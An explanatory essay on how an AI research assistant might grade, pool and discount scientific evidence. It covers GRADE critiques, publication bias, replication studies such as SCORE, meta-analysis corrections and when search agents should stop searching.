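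Tayebi Arasteh also tested whether a claim's grade could be predicted from a model's activations, the lists of numbers it produces as it reads the claim. A linear readout, which is a formula that weights and adds these numbers, learned to predict the grade from about 14,000 other claims. The readout's AUROC for each grade is the percent chance that it scores a random claim with that grade above a random claim without it. Random guessing would give 50, and a perfect readout would give 100. The median across the 22 models was 71.8.

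Further tests suggest that the readout mostly picked up the wording of the claims, so it doesn't show that the models know how strong the evidence is but fail to say so. A classifier that only counted words and fragments of words scored 78.9, higher than any of the readouts. Adding the activations to the word counts made the predictions worse for all 22 models. The smallest model had the best readout, which would be odd if the signal came from medical knowledge.

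A claim's words could predict its grade because the claims came from sources that differed in style and typical grade. For example, nearly all the "very low" claims came from a database of trial reports, while most of the "high" ones came from a list of overturned medical practices or from the findings of a public health task force. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the readout on two grading systems and tested it on a third, the score fell to 52.0, close to chance. Within a single source, where differences between sources can't help, the score was 59.9.

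The comparison with the stated grades was also uneven. The readout learned from thousands of graded examples, while the models were given none, or eight in a second test. The grade was "low" for 48.5% of the test claims, so always answering "low" would have been right slightly more often than the typical readout. In the full set, 96% of the grades came from an automated score for the quality of a single trial. The claims didn't describe the trials' methods, so even an expert would have struggled to guess these grades.

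The study is therefore weak evidence that models have hidden knowledge of how strong evidence is. It is better evidence that a model's grade means very little when the model sees only the claim. MedEvidence's grading prompt gave models the studies, but it didn't help the best model either. An assistant that reports a grade should at least show the deductions behind it so that readers can check them.

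### Objections to hierarchies

The most common objection to ranking evidence by study design is that a careless trial can be worse than a careful cohort study. The philosopher John Worrall adds that randomising doesn't guarantee that the two groups in a particular trial are alike, since they can still differ by chance in ways that nobody measured. Jacob Stegenga, also a philosopher, thinks medicine should give up even the most sophisticated evidence hierarchies.

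Statisticians usually answer Worrall that confidence intervals already allow for this kind of bad luck. On the question of quality, GRADE's defenders reply that a study's design sets only the starting level of certainty. *Core GRADE 4* describes a study of more than 97,000 people who had outpatient colonoscopies. It had no comparison group, which would normally mean very low certainty about a treatment's effects. But people who haven't had a colonoscopy rarely develop a perforated bowel in any given month, so Guyatt and colleagues accept the study's figure of 0.85 perforations per 1,000 procedures as high-certainty evidence. If SCEPTER classed the study as a case series, the study's score could not exceed 0.40.

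This reply works for GRADE but not for systems that score only the study design. GRADE can also be misused. In a letter about *Why Core GRADE is needed*, a BMJ reader complained that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed studies instead of evaluating them rigorously.

Another objection is that a trial's result may not apply to other people. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a trial can show that a treatment worked for its participants, but that much more is needed to show that it will work for someone else. Reviewers using GRADE treat this as indirectness, the subject of *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025). If the sleep trials had enrolled only young adults and the user were 80, reviewers could lower the certainty by one level.

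That answer is reasonable but incomplete. To decide whether age matters, a reviewer needs to know something about how the supplement works, and the Oxford table ranks that kind of reasoning lowest. An assistant that filtered out everything except trials and reviews might lack the information to judge whether the trials apply.

Some questions can't be studied with randomised trials. Nobody could assign people to smoke for thirty years, for example. GRADE allows for this by letting reviewers raise the rating of observational evidence. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over, and the risk grows with the number of cigarettes, so the evidence can move from low to high certainty. Evidence for small effects is harder to upgrade. If a pollutant raises the risk of a disease by 10%, the evidence may stay at low certainty even when many good studies agree. Critics see this as a bias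 against whole fields of research. A defender would say that hidden confounding could produce a difference that small.

Reviewers can also start observational evidence at a higher certainty rating if they use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool that counts confounding as part of the risk of bias. According to *Core GRADE 4*, the final ratings should be the same either way, but teams often use the tool incorrectly and find it slow.

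GRADE's defenders are least convincing when they answer the objection that graders disagree. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt and colleagues compare three reviews that had different rules for rating a study at high risk of bias. A review of drugs to prevent stomach bleeding required one serious flaw, one of red meat required two out of seven, and one of antipsychotics and fractures required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues think requiring one or two flaws is reasonable and requiring more is questionable. They also admit that nobody knows, or is likely to find out, how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

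They recommend that reviewers state their threshold and the reason for it. This lets readers see where two reviews disagree, though it doesn't make the grade correct. An assistant can explain a grade more easily than a journal article can. It could label the sleep trials "low certainty: down one level because participants could identify the supplement, down one because the interval includes an important benefit", and let a reader who disagrees with a deduction undo it.

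### Outside medicine

An assistant shouldn't expect the schemes used in other fields to match GRADE. Criminologists and economists who evaluate public policies often use the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale. It scores single studies from 1, for a simple correlation, to 5, for random assignment, so it has the weaknesses of any scheme that ranks studies by their design. In education, the US government's What Works Clearinghouse gives its top rating to well-run randomised trials, while studies that compare similar groups without random assignment can at best meet its standards "with reservations".

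Climate science can't rely on trials because there is no second planet to compare with ours. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, bases its statements of confidence on the quality, amount and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree about it. This approach suits questions that models, measurements and physical theory all help to answer, but it leaves more to the raters' judgement.

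Psychology has no grading scheme as widely used as GRADE is in medicine. For a psychological claim, an assistant would have to look at what a grade would normally summarise, such as how many people took part and whether the researchers published their analysis plan before collecting data. It would also need to check whether anyone had repeated the study and got the same result.

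## Allowing for publication bias and failed replication

In a classic psychology experiment, people walked more slowly after seeing words about old age. According to *The Bayesian audit*, later replications (new tests with new data) either didn't find the effect or found that it depended on what the experimenters expected. An assistant that describes the experiment should report these results too.

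Most studies have not been retested, so the assistant usually has to decide how far to trust a single positive result, even though published results tend to overstate effects.

### Why published effects are too large

Suppose 80 teams each test the same sleep treatment on 64 people, and the treatment improves sleep by 0.2 standard deviations. As in trial D of the earlier example, the standard error is 0.25, so a benefit is significant only if the estimate is at least 0.49 (1.96 × 0.25). About ten teams will get such a result, and their estimates will average 0.61. If journals publish only those ten trials, the average published effect will be three times the true one, although nobody cheated or made a mistake.

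This inflation, called the winner's curse, comes from the combination of publication bias, which hides the other 70 trials, and low statistical power. Power is the probability that a study will get a significant result when the effect is real. Here it is only 12%, so a team needs a lucky sample to reach significance. With 1,600 people per trial, power would be about 98%. Nearly every team would then get a significant result, and the published average would be close to 0.2 even if journals rejected the rest.

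### How likely a positive result is to be true

Low power also raises the share of positive results that are false. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. With 20% power and a 5% false positive rate, they get 40 positive results from the true hypotheses and 40 from the 800 false ones, so only half of the positive results are true. With 80% power, they would get 160 from the true hypotheses, and 80% of the positive results would be true.

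Now suppose another team tries to replicate one of the 80 positive results with 90% power. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the original claim is true:

after a success: 0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%

after a failure: 0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 10%

One good replication is therefore far stronger evidence than the original study. But if the replication also had only 20% power, a failure would lower the probability that the claim is true only from 50% to 46%. An assistant should check how large the replication was before reporting that a claim "failed to replicate".

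In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) made similar calculations for real studies. They used estimates of how true effects are distributed in three sets of published experiments to calculate how often a repeat with the same number of participants would be significant in the same direction. This rate depends on the original p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.

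| Original p-value | Economics | Psychology | Social science in *Nature* and *Science* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |

In economics, a finding needs a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance of replicating, and only 3 of the 18 findings met that standard.

Most of the just-significant economics findings are probably not false, though. Vu and Faridani estimate a 16% probability that such a finding reflects a near-zero effect. A successful replication with the same sample size lowers this to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%, because small studies often miss real effects. For the experiments in *Nature* and *Science*, the probability before any replication is 76%. An assistant that treated "p = 0.05" the same way in both literatures would badly misjudge the findings in one of them.

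### The SCORE replications

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a research programme whose replication results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. Some teams collected new data, while others used existing data that the original researchers hadn't analysed. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

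The most common measure of replication success is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By this measure, 55.1% of the claims replicated, as did 49.3% of the papers when each paper counted equally. Rates by paper ranged from 42.5% in economics (24 papers) to 63.1% in education (13 papers), but the differences between disciplines could easily be due to chance.

Tyner and colleagues applied twelve other measures, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest measure required the original estimate to lie inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, so a replication that found a real but much smaller effect counted as a failure. The most lenient measure pooled the two studies and tested whether the combined effect was significant, so an inflated original result could count toward its own confirmation. An assistant that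 reports "about half of findings replicate" should therefore say what counted as replicating.

The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the researchers chose only positive results to retest, but there were few negative results to choose from. When they recorded every result for the relevant claims in 200 papers, 89.6% of the 3,066 results were significant. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of results would be significant. Unless the studies had unusually high power, the papers must have left out many negative results.

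Other projects have found replication rates above and below SCORE's. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported that 36% of significant psychology findings replicated. Later projects replicated 11 of 18 economics experiments (61%) and 13 of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (62%). In preclinical cancer biology, 40% of positive effects replicated on at least three of five measures.

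These rates can't be used to rank the fields by reliability, because the projects chose studies and sample sizes in different ways. Vu and Faridani estimate that replicators' choice of sample size raised the rates in the psychology, economics and *Nature* and *Science* projects by 30% to 36%, compared with replications that used the original sample sizes.

### Why the replication rate is not the share of true findings

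A replication rate mixes the share of true claims with the power of the replications:

replication rate = share true × power + (1 − share true) × false-positive rate

The false-positive rate is 2.5%, since the result must also be in the right direction. The median SCORE replication had about 545 participants, enough to detect a correlation of 0.25 almost every time but a correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. A replication rate of 49.3% would therefore mean that about 48% of the claims were true if all the true effects were 0.25, or about 75% if they were all 0.10. Tyner and colleagues report high power, but that is for detecting the original effects, which were probably inflated.

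van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the SCORE data and found that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to say whether the replication succeeded. They preferred to estimate the size of the effect from both studies, correcting for the selection of significant originals. One of their methods gives probabilities to four possible sizes. For 211 pairs of studies, the average probabilities were 28% for no effect, 32% for a small effect, 26% for a medium one and 15% for a large one. For 23% of pairs, no size reached a probability of 75%.

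These figures are based on the assumptions that the original and the replication measured the same true effect, and that this effect could have only four possible sizes. Still, they suggest that many of the effects that failed to replicate were small rather than absent.

A claim can also replicate and still be false. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication may share the same confounding or faulty measures. Repeated surveys of magnesium users, for instance, could all be confounded by how much those people exercise. So a successful replication makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't remove the risk of bias discussed in the previous section.

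### Whether an assistant could discount each study separately

A flat discount treats a careful study of 5,000 people like a weak study of 50. An assistant could do better if it could predict which claims will replicate.

People can predict to some extent which findings will replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) describes two SCORE projects that collected forecasts for 3,000 papers. One used prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a claim replicates, so the price serves as a probability. The other used structured group discussions. In both, the forecasts had a median 76% chance of rating a claim that replicated above one that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. But only 37 replications were available to check the forecasts.

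Forecasters also tend to be too optimistic. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (2026), Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues ran markets on classic experiments in social psychology and decision-making. The markets predicted that 70% would replicate, but 57% did.

Prediction markets are too slow for a search assistant, but Vu and Faridani's method needs only a p-value and the right curve for the field. They compared it with the markets on 70 studies using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Their method scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The markets did better on the experiments in *Nature* and *Science* and worse on the economics studies. The near-tie is encouraging for an assistant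 because the p-value, which it can read from the paper, seems to capture much of what expert traders know.

More elaborate automated methods have performed worse. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) describe three AI systems they built for SCORE to predict experts' assessments. The systems matched the spread of the experts' judgements modestly well but couldn't distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

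*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tests a related system, in which software agents trade in a simulated market. The researchers trained the agents on 402 past replications and tested them on 30 new claims. The agents predicted that all 30 would replicate, with prices between 0.61 and 0.76, but only 17 did. Those prices give a Brier score of 0.249, almost the same as the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every claim. Adding human traders improved the score only to 0.246.

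### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The largest recent test is the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), a public competition run by the Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that also coordinated SCORE's replications. The organisers gave teams the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, key statistics such as the p-value. Teams could use language models, agents or any other automated method. The organisers compared each team's best set of forecasts with a constant forecast of 50%.

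| Round | Claims scored | Replicated | Teams that beat the constant | Gap between top- and bottom-rated fifths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | about 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The last column compares replication rates for the claims the teams rated most and least likely to replicate. In round 2, about 78% of the top-rated fifth replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom-rated fifth. By then, the teams had received the round 1 outcomes to train on. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*, median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%.

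Round 3 was a harder test of whether the methods would work elsewhere, because its claims came from a separate project on health behaviour. The forecasts were still informative, but the Center for Open Science found that claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than predicted. Fewer claims replicated than in the earlier rounds, which may have made the teams' forecasts too high, and 41 claims is a small sample. Comparing only each team's best entry also makes the methods look better than they are, since a user wouldn't know in advance which entry would be best.

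After round 2, the Center for Open Science said that models would need to consistently score below 0.20 to be a practical way to evaluate research. This is a much stricter standard than scoring below 0.25.

Another approach is to have language models play the participants. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) gave four models the questions from 14 psychology studies, collected up to 1,000 responses per set-up, and checked whether the simulated data supported the original finding. The researchers highlight an F1 score of 77% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. F1 combines the share of replicable studies a model identifies with how often it is right when it calls a study replicable. That run covered 11 usable studies, 7 of which had replicated, so calling all 11 replicable would have scored 78%. The models are old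 and the sample is tiny, so we can infer little from this about what current models could do, but it shows why every such result needs to be compared with the score from giving the same answer for every study.

### When a base rate is the better discount

A base rate is the share of similar claims that have replicated. Using it as the prediction for every claim doesn't separate good studies from bad ones, but the predictions won't do badly overall unless the rate is far off. An assistant that predicted a 54% chance of replication for every claim in round 3, roughly the rate from the earlier rounds, would have scored about 0.255. A constant 50% would have scored slightly better, and some of the teams' models scored considerably worse than either.

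The base rate is therefore the better discount when nobody has tested the assistant's forecasts on that kind of claim, or when the assistant knows only from an abstract that a result was "significant". If the paper gives an exact p-value and the field has a curve like Vu and Faridani's, the curve is better. It already reflects how common large and small effects are in the field, so the assistant shouldn't also apply the base rate. A direct replication with high power should outweigh both.

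Using a base rate from another field is risky. Vu and Faridani estimate that an economics finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 34% chance of replicating if it comes from a randomised trial, and a 43% to 50% chance in several kinds of observational study, mostly because those studies are larger. SCORE's replication rate of about half is for positive claims in the social sciences, so it would be a poor guide to a large drug trial and doesn't apply to studies that found no effect.

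No other single signal seems able to replace these. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the SCORE programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. An assistant that checked whether a paper shared its data, for example, would learn something useful about the paper, but not whether its claim would replicate.

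The assistant should discount the size of an effect as well as the probability that it exists. If a social science study reports a correlation of 0.25, the assistant could add that the typical correlation was about 0.10 when researchers retested similar claims. That would help a reader more than just warning that many studies fail to replicate.

### Meta-analyses inherit the bias

Combining studies doesn't remove publication bias. If an assistant pooled the ten published trials of the sleep treatment, it would estimate an effect of 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.77, far above the true effect of 0.2. The interval is narrow because it is calculated as if the ten trials were all the evidence, and more published trials would narrow it further around the wrong value. Measuring heterogeneity wouldn't reveal the bias either. The published estimates would cluster just above 0.49,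 so I² would usually be zero.

Researchers can measure the problem by comparing meta-analyses with multi-laboratory replications, in which many teams follow a shared plan and report the result whatever it is. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison by Kvarven and colleagues, who found 15 psychology topics with both. The meta-analysis gave a significantly larger effect than the replication in 12 of the 15, and on average across the topics its estimate was nearly three times as large.

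Li and colleagues give the example of whether babies prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with them. A meta-analysis of 34 studies with 840 infants put the effect at 0.67 standard deviations. A replication project with 2,329 infants in 67 laboratories found 0.35. The preference is real, but an assistant that relied on the meta-analysis would have reported it as about twice as strong as the replication found.

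Publication bias may not explain all of these gaps. A meta-analysis covers studies with different participants and procedures, while a multi-laboratory project usually standardises them, so the two may estimate somewhat different effects. Li and colleagues also cite work by Mathur and VanderWeele, who found that publication bias was generally mild across many meta-analyses in medicine and psychology, but much worse in the five they examined from developmental psychology. The threefold figure shouldn't become a standard discount for meta-analyses of medical trials.

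### Funnel plots and corrections

The traditional check for missing studies is a funnel plot. Each study is a point, with its effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, and the most precise studies are at the top. Small studies scatter more widely than large ones, so a complete set forms an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one of the bottom corners is empty.

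An uneven funnel can have other causes. Small trials may enrol sicker patients, who have more room to improve, or may have worse blinding. The *Cochrane Handbook* advises against testing for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, because chance can produce almost any pattern. An even funnel can still be missing studies. The ten published sleep trials all have the same standard error, so they would form a single row, with no larger trials for comparison.

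Some methods use the same pattern to correct the estimate. Trim-and-fill adds mirror images of the studies that make the funnel uneven. PET-PEESE fits a line or curve to the studies' effects and standard errors, then uses it to estimate the effect in a study with a standard error of zero. For the five invented trials in the earlier sections, the straight-line version changes the fixed-effect estimate from 0.06 to −0.20. This suggests that the supplement harms sleep, although the lowest result in any trial was −0.02. The example assumes that no trials were missing, so there was no publication bias to correct.

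A selection model instead describes how results reach publication. A common version, the three-parameter model, estimates the average effect, the spread of true effects, and how much less often non-significant results are published. Suppose journals publish all ten significant sleep trials and ten of the other 70, whose effects average 0.14. Pooling these 20 gives 0.38. Each published non-significant trial represents seven of the original 70, so giving it seven times the weight brings the estimate back to 0.20.

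It is hard for the assistant to know that the number is seven. If it assumed three, it would get 0.26. If journals had published no non-significant trials, it would have nothing to reweight. Estimating the number from the published studies is unreliable when there are few of them. Li and colleagues suggest this is one reason the usual corrections (trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and the three-parameter model) did not bring the meta-analyses meaningfully closer to the replications in Kvarven and colleagues' comparison.

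Li and colleagues instead assume a severity of publication bias based on many meta-analyses in the field, and correct for it. In simulations and in tests on two infant research projects, this reduced the tendency to predict effects that were too large. But in one of the projects, the method's 95% prediction intervals still contained fewer than 95% of the laboratories' results.

An assistant can run this kind of correction under several assumptions about how severe publication bias is and report the range of results. If the sleep estimate stayed above the smallest important difference even assuming significant results were ten times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones, the reader could have more confidence in it. For medical treatments, the assistant can also search trial registries for completed trials with no published results, which is better than guessing how many are missing.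 If a large multi-laboratory replication exists, the assistant should put that result first and explain why the older meta-analysis found a bigger effect.

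## When one study is enough

Pooling studies, grading them and correcting for missing ones takes time, and on some questions a single study would give the same answer. An assistant therefore needs a rule for when to stop searching.

### Deciding whether to search again

Another search is worth making if

chance of finding a new study × chance that it changes the conclusion × cost of a wrong conclusion > cost of the search

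Suppose a wrong answer about a sleep supplement would lead someone to waste $60 on tablets, and another search, including the wait, costs the equivalent of 10 cents. The assistant should search again if there is more than a 1 in 600 chance that the search would change its conclusion. For a cancer drug, the threshold would be far lower.

The assistant can judge how easily a new study would change the conclusion from the studies it already has. Let m be their fixed-effect estimate, W the sum of their weights, w the weight of a new trial, and t the smallest effect that matters. The new trial moves the estimate exactly to t if its own result is

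x = t + (W / w) × (t − m)

In the example of the five invented trials, t is 0.2. After trial A alone, m is 0.80 and W is only 8. A new trial as large as E would overturn the claim of an important benefit if it found an effect below 0.17, which could easily happen, so the assistant should keep searching. After it also reads E, m is 0.02 and W is 164. A 400-person trial would then have to find an effect above 0.49 to restore the claim.

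| Trials read | Fixed-effect estimate | Random-effects estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 (0.11 to 1.49) | 0.80 (0.11 to 1.49) |
| A, E | 0.02 (−0.13 to 0.17) | 0.32 (−0.47 to 1.11) |
| A, E, B | 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.13 to 0.36) |
| A, E, B, C | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | 0.08 (−0.08 to 0.24) |
| All five | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.17) | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) |

Neither method supports stopping at A. The fixed-effect method would allow the assistant to stop after two trials. The random-effects method would justify also reading B and probably C, because A and E differ by more than chance easily explains, and two trials can't show which one is unusual.

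Current agents don't reliably stop at the right time. *DoGBench* (2026) cites the SeekBench test, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Other agents keep searching after judging their results useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes attempts to fix this with better instructions. One small model stopped earlier when told it could answer without evidence, but it did so regardless of what it had found. Agents that were told their search budget searched until it ran out. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt helped only partly, so having software enforce the rule seems safer.

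What the software checks also matters. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) stops an agent once its documents support every claim the answer needs. On three sets of questions that each require several facts, this reduced redundant searching and largely preserved accuracy. It could fail badly on a disputed question, because trial A fully supports the claim that the supplement improves sleep. The method in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) relies mainly on how many new documents each search returns. If few are new but parts of the question remain uncovered, it prompts the agent to search in another direction instead of telling it to stop. If "trials that found no benefit" were one of those parts, an agent that kept retrieving trial A would have to change its query.

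### What cumulative meta-analyses show

A cumulative meta-analysis recalculates the pooled estimate each time another trial appears, much as in the table above. *Accumulating Research* (Clarke, Brice and Chalmers, 2014) collected 50 reports containing more than 1,500 such analyses. Nearly all the analyses were retrospective, so they show what doctors could have known and when.

The best-known case is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that it reduced the odds of dying by 26% (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92). Another 25 trials with 34,542 patients narrowed the confidence interval but hardly changed the estimate. Meanwhile, medical textbooks overlooked strong trial evidence about both helpful and lethal heart attack treatments.

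The first trial of aprotinin, a drug to reduce bleeding in heart surgery, had 22 patients and found 97% lower odds of needing a blood transfusion. After twelve trials the pooled reduction in odds was 75%, and after more than 8,000 patients it was 66%. Someone who cited the first trial would have been right that the drug worked but would have greatly overstated its effect.

Sometimes more searching can't help because the decisive study doesn't exist yet. Over 23 years, 16 small trials of steroids for head injuries failed to show whether the drugs reduced or increased deaths. A very large trial then found that they increased deaths. Before that trial, an assistant could only have stopped searching and said that nobody knew.

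Clarke and colleagues also describe Herbison and colleagues' analysis of 65 meta-analyses, in which the estimate came within 10% of its final value after a median of four studies. That is encouraging for an assistant that reads only a few studies, but Herbison and colleagues couldn't predict which estimates would keep changing.

An assistant also shouldn't stop as soon as a pooled result becomes significant. If a treatment does nothing, testing the pooled result after each of five equally large trials gives about a 14% chance of at least one false positive, instead of 5%. Sequential methods correct for this repeated testing. *Estimating the sample size of sham-controlled randomized controlled trials using existing evidence* applies one to renal denervation, a procedure that destroys nerves around the kidney arteries to lower blood pressure. After four trials with 755 patients, the procedure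 had lowered blood pressure by 2.8 mmHg more than a sham operation, and the result remained significant after the correction. The next two trials, which enrolled 226 people, were arguably unnecessary.

### When one source is the right citation

The best case for citing the first relevant study comes from *How Often Does an Individual Trial Agree with Its Corresponding Meta-Analysis?* (Tam, Tang and colleagues, 2014), which compared 647 meta-analyses with the earliest trial in each. When that trial was significant, the meta-analysis was significant in the same direction 84% of the time. Significant trials picked at random agreed with their meta-analyses about as often. Since the fifth trial typically appeared 6.5 years after the first, Tam and colleagues think a significant first trial can justify a cautious recommendation in urgent cases.

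This is evidence that one positive trial is often right about whether a treatment works. But 57% of the meta-analyses were significant overall, and publication bias could make both a trial and its meta-analysis wrong. The measure also ignores the size of the effect, so the first aprotinin trial would count as agreeing with its meta-analysis. A non-significant first trial was much less informative, since only 58% of the meta-analyses that followed one were also non-significant.

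The largest trial alone can give a different effect size from all the trials combined. Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019) recalculated 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses using only the largest trial in each, in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*. Statistical significance stayed the same in 81%, but the odds ratio changed by 30% or more in 34%. Some of those changes may have made the estimate more accurate, because the smaller trials were more often at risk of bias.

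In *Can we rely on the best trial?*, Glasziou, Shepperd and Brassey (2010) also report 81% agreement, in their case between the most precise trial and the whole review. That figure includes reviews with only one trial, where the trial and the review had to agree. Without those reviews, their counts give 96 out of 132, or 73%. They suggest relying on the most precise trial only when there is no meta-analysis, the trial is well conducted, and its confidence interval excludes any value that would change the decision.

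An assistant can usefully check whether a study's confidence interval rules out an important benefit. Trial E's interval, −0.18 to 0.14, excludes an important benefit of 0.2, so E alone could support the answer that the supplement does little. Trial A fails this test because its interval runs from 0.11 to 1.49. However, the assistant must look for the other trials before it can know that E outweighs them, and abstracts often leave out the confidence interval.

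A current systematic review can also be enough, because its authors have already weighed the evidence. The assistant should check when they last searched for studies and look for trials published since then.

For some questions there is only one study to cite. Of the 200 Cochrane reviews that Glasziou and colleagues sampled, 35 had a single trial and 12 had none. An assistant that cites a single trial because it found no others should say so, so that readers don't assume it is one of many.

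If a user asks what a particular study found, that study is the right source. The assistant should still mention if the study has been retracted or if a large trial contradicts it.

### Large trials against meta-analyses

When a large trial and a meta-analysis of smaller ones disagree, it isn't obvious which to cite. *Discrepancies Between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials* (LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues, 1997) compared 12 large trials with 19 earlier meta-analyses on the same questions. The meta-analyses failed to predict the large trials' results 35% of the time, which seemed to seriously weaken the case for pooling studies.

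Much of the disagreement came from counting a failure whenever one result was statistically significant and the other wasn't, even when the estimates were close. The estimates themselves differed significantly in only 5 of 40 comparisons. Cappelleri, Ioannidis and colleagues (1996), in *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials*, had compared estimates in 79 meta-analyses and found agreement in 90%. They could also explain most of the disagreements, for example by differences in how often untreated patients had the outcome.

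Another reply is that large trials disagree with one another too. *Discrepancies among megatrials* (Furukawa, Streiner and Hori, 2000) examined 289 pairs of trials, each with more than 1,000 people, that had tested the same treatment for the same outcome. The results were statistically compatible in 73% of the pairs, the same figure as for the trials in LeLorier and colleagues' article. So a meta-analysis that disagrees with one large trial is not necessarily wrong.

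The most recent comparison, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024), largely supports pooling. It covered 82 mega-trials, each with more than 10,000 people, and found that their odds ratios for the main outcome were the same, on average, as those in smaller trials (ratio 1.00, interval 0.97 to 1.04). But smaller trials published before the first mega-trial gave results about 5% too favourable. Most of these trials concerned heart disease, and many of the "smaller" ones had thousands of patients, so the findings are weak evidence about supplements tested on 33 people. When a very large trial contradicts several small early ones, the assistant should lead with the large trial and mention the conflict.

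### CLEAR

*CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) describes a system that may search again when it finds disagreement. A model answers a medical question three times, once from memory, once from a fixed medical collection and once from a web search. It then compares the answers and their evidence, and decides whether to keep an existing answer, accept the one from the web, or search further.

CLEAR lets a web result replace an answer on which memory and the collection agree only if the result addresses the disagreement directly, comes from a credible source, explicitly supports the new answer, and explains why the old one fits less well. If the system would otherwise keep the old answer despite a credible challenge, it must re-examine that answer. If neither check settles the matter, the model writes a new query about the specific conflict, up to a set number of searches.

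With Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, CLEAR's standard version answered 73.7% of 655 specialist exam questions correctly. The best simpler method scored 66.9%, and a version of CLEAR with more planning and searching scored 78.2%. With OpenAI's stronger o3-mini, the standard version scored 85.0%, only six questions better than the 84.1% o3-mini scored unaided. Using only the web lowered o3-mini's score to 78.3%, so checking web results before accepting them seems worthwhile.

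Two other results need more caution. On MedRBench, a set of patient cases, CLEAR raised o3-mini's score from 71.3 to 82.4. But the web search found the published case report behind the question for 60% of the diagnosis cases and 75% of the treatment cases, so some of the gain may come from finding the answer rather than weighing evidence. On 1,000 difficult health conversations, CLEAR lowered o3-mini's score from 0.33 to 0.24. The version with more searching matched the unaided model's score to four decimal places, so it may have kept the original answers.

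The follow-up searches had little effect. Across 2,428 exam questions, Qwen made 123 follow-up searches and revised its answer after 12 of them. Wang and colleagues credit these searches with a gain of 0.91 percentage points, or 22 questions. But 12 revisions can correct at most 12 answers, so at least ten of the extra correct answers probably reflect variation between runs. The low revision rate still fits the stopping rule, under which most further searches shouldn't change the answer.

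### Objections to weighing

Pooling studies by precision lets one large new trial outweigh several small older ones. Adding E to trials A and D, for example, lowers the estimate from 0.47 to 0.05. For streptokinase, pooling would have challenged the textbooks. Weighing evidence can still entrench accepted opinion if the assistant counts studies as votes or discards dissenting papers, since a new finding always starts out outnumbered. It can also do so when the older studies share a flaw. Ten large observational studies with the same confounding can outweigh one careful trial unless the assistant discounts them first.

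Showing the work only partly answers the complaint that weighing evidence hides the machine's judgement. A reader can rerun a calculation from a list of trials, effects and standard errors. Judgements about a trial's conduct are harder to check, because a model's stated reasons may not match its verdict, as happened when models rated the risk of bias. The complaint still holds for those judgements, and an assistant should quote the passage it relied on.

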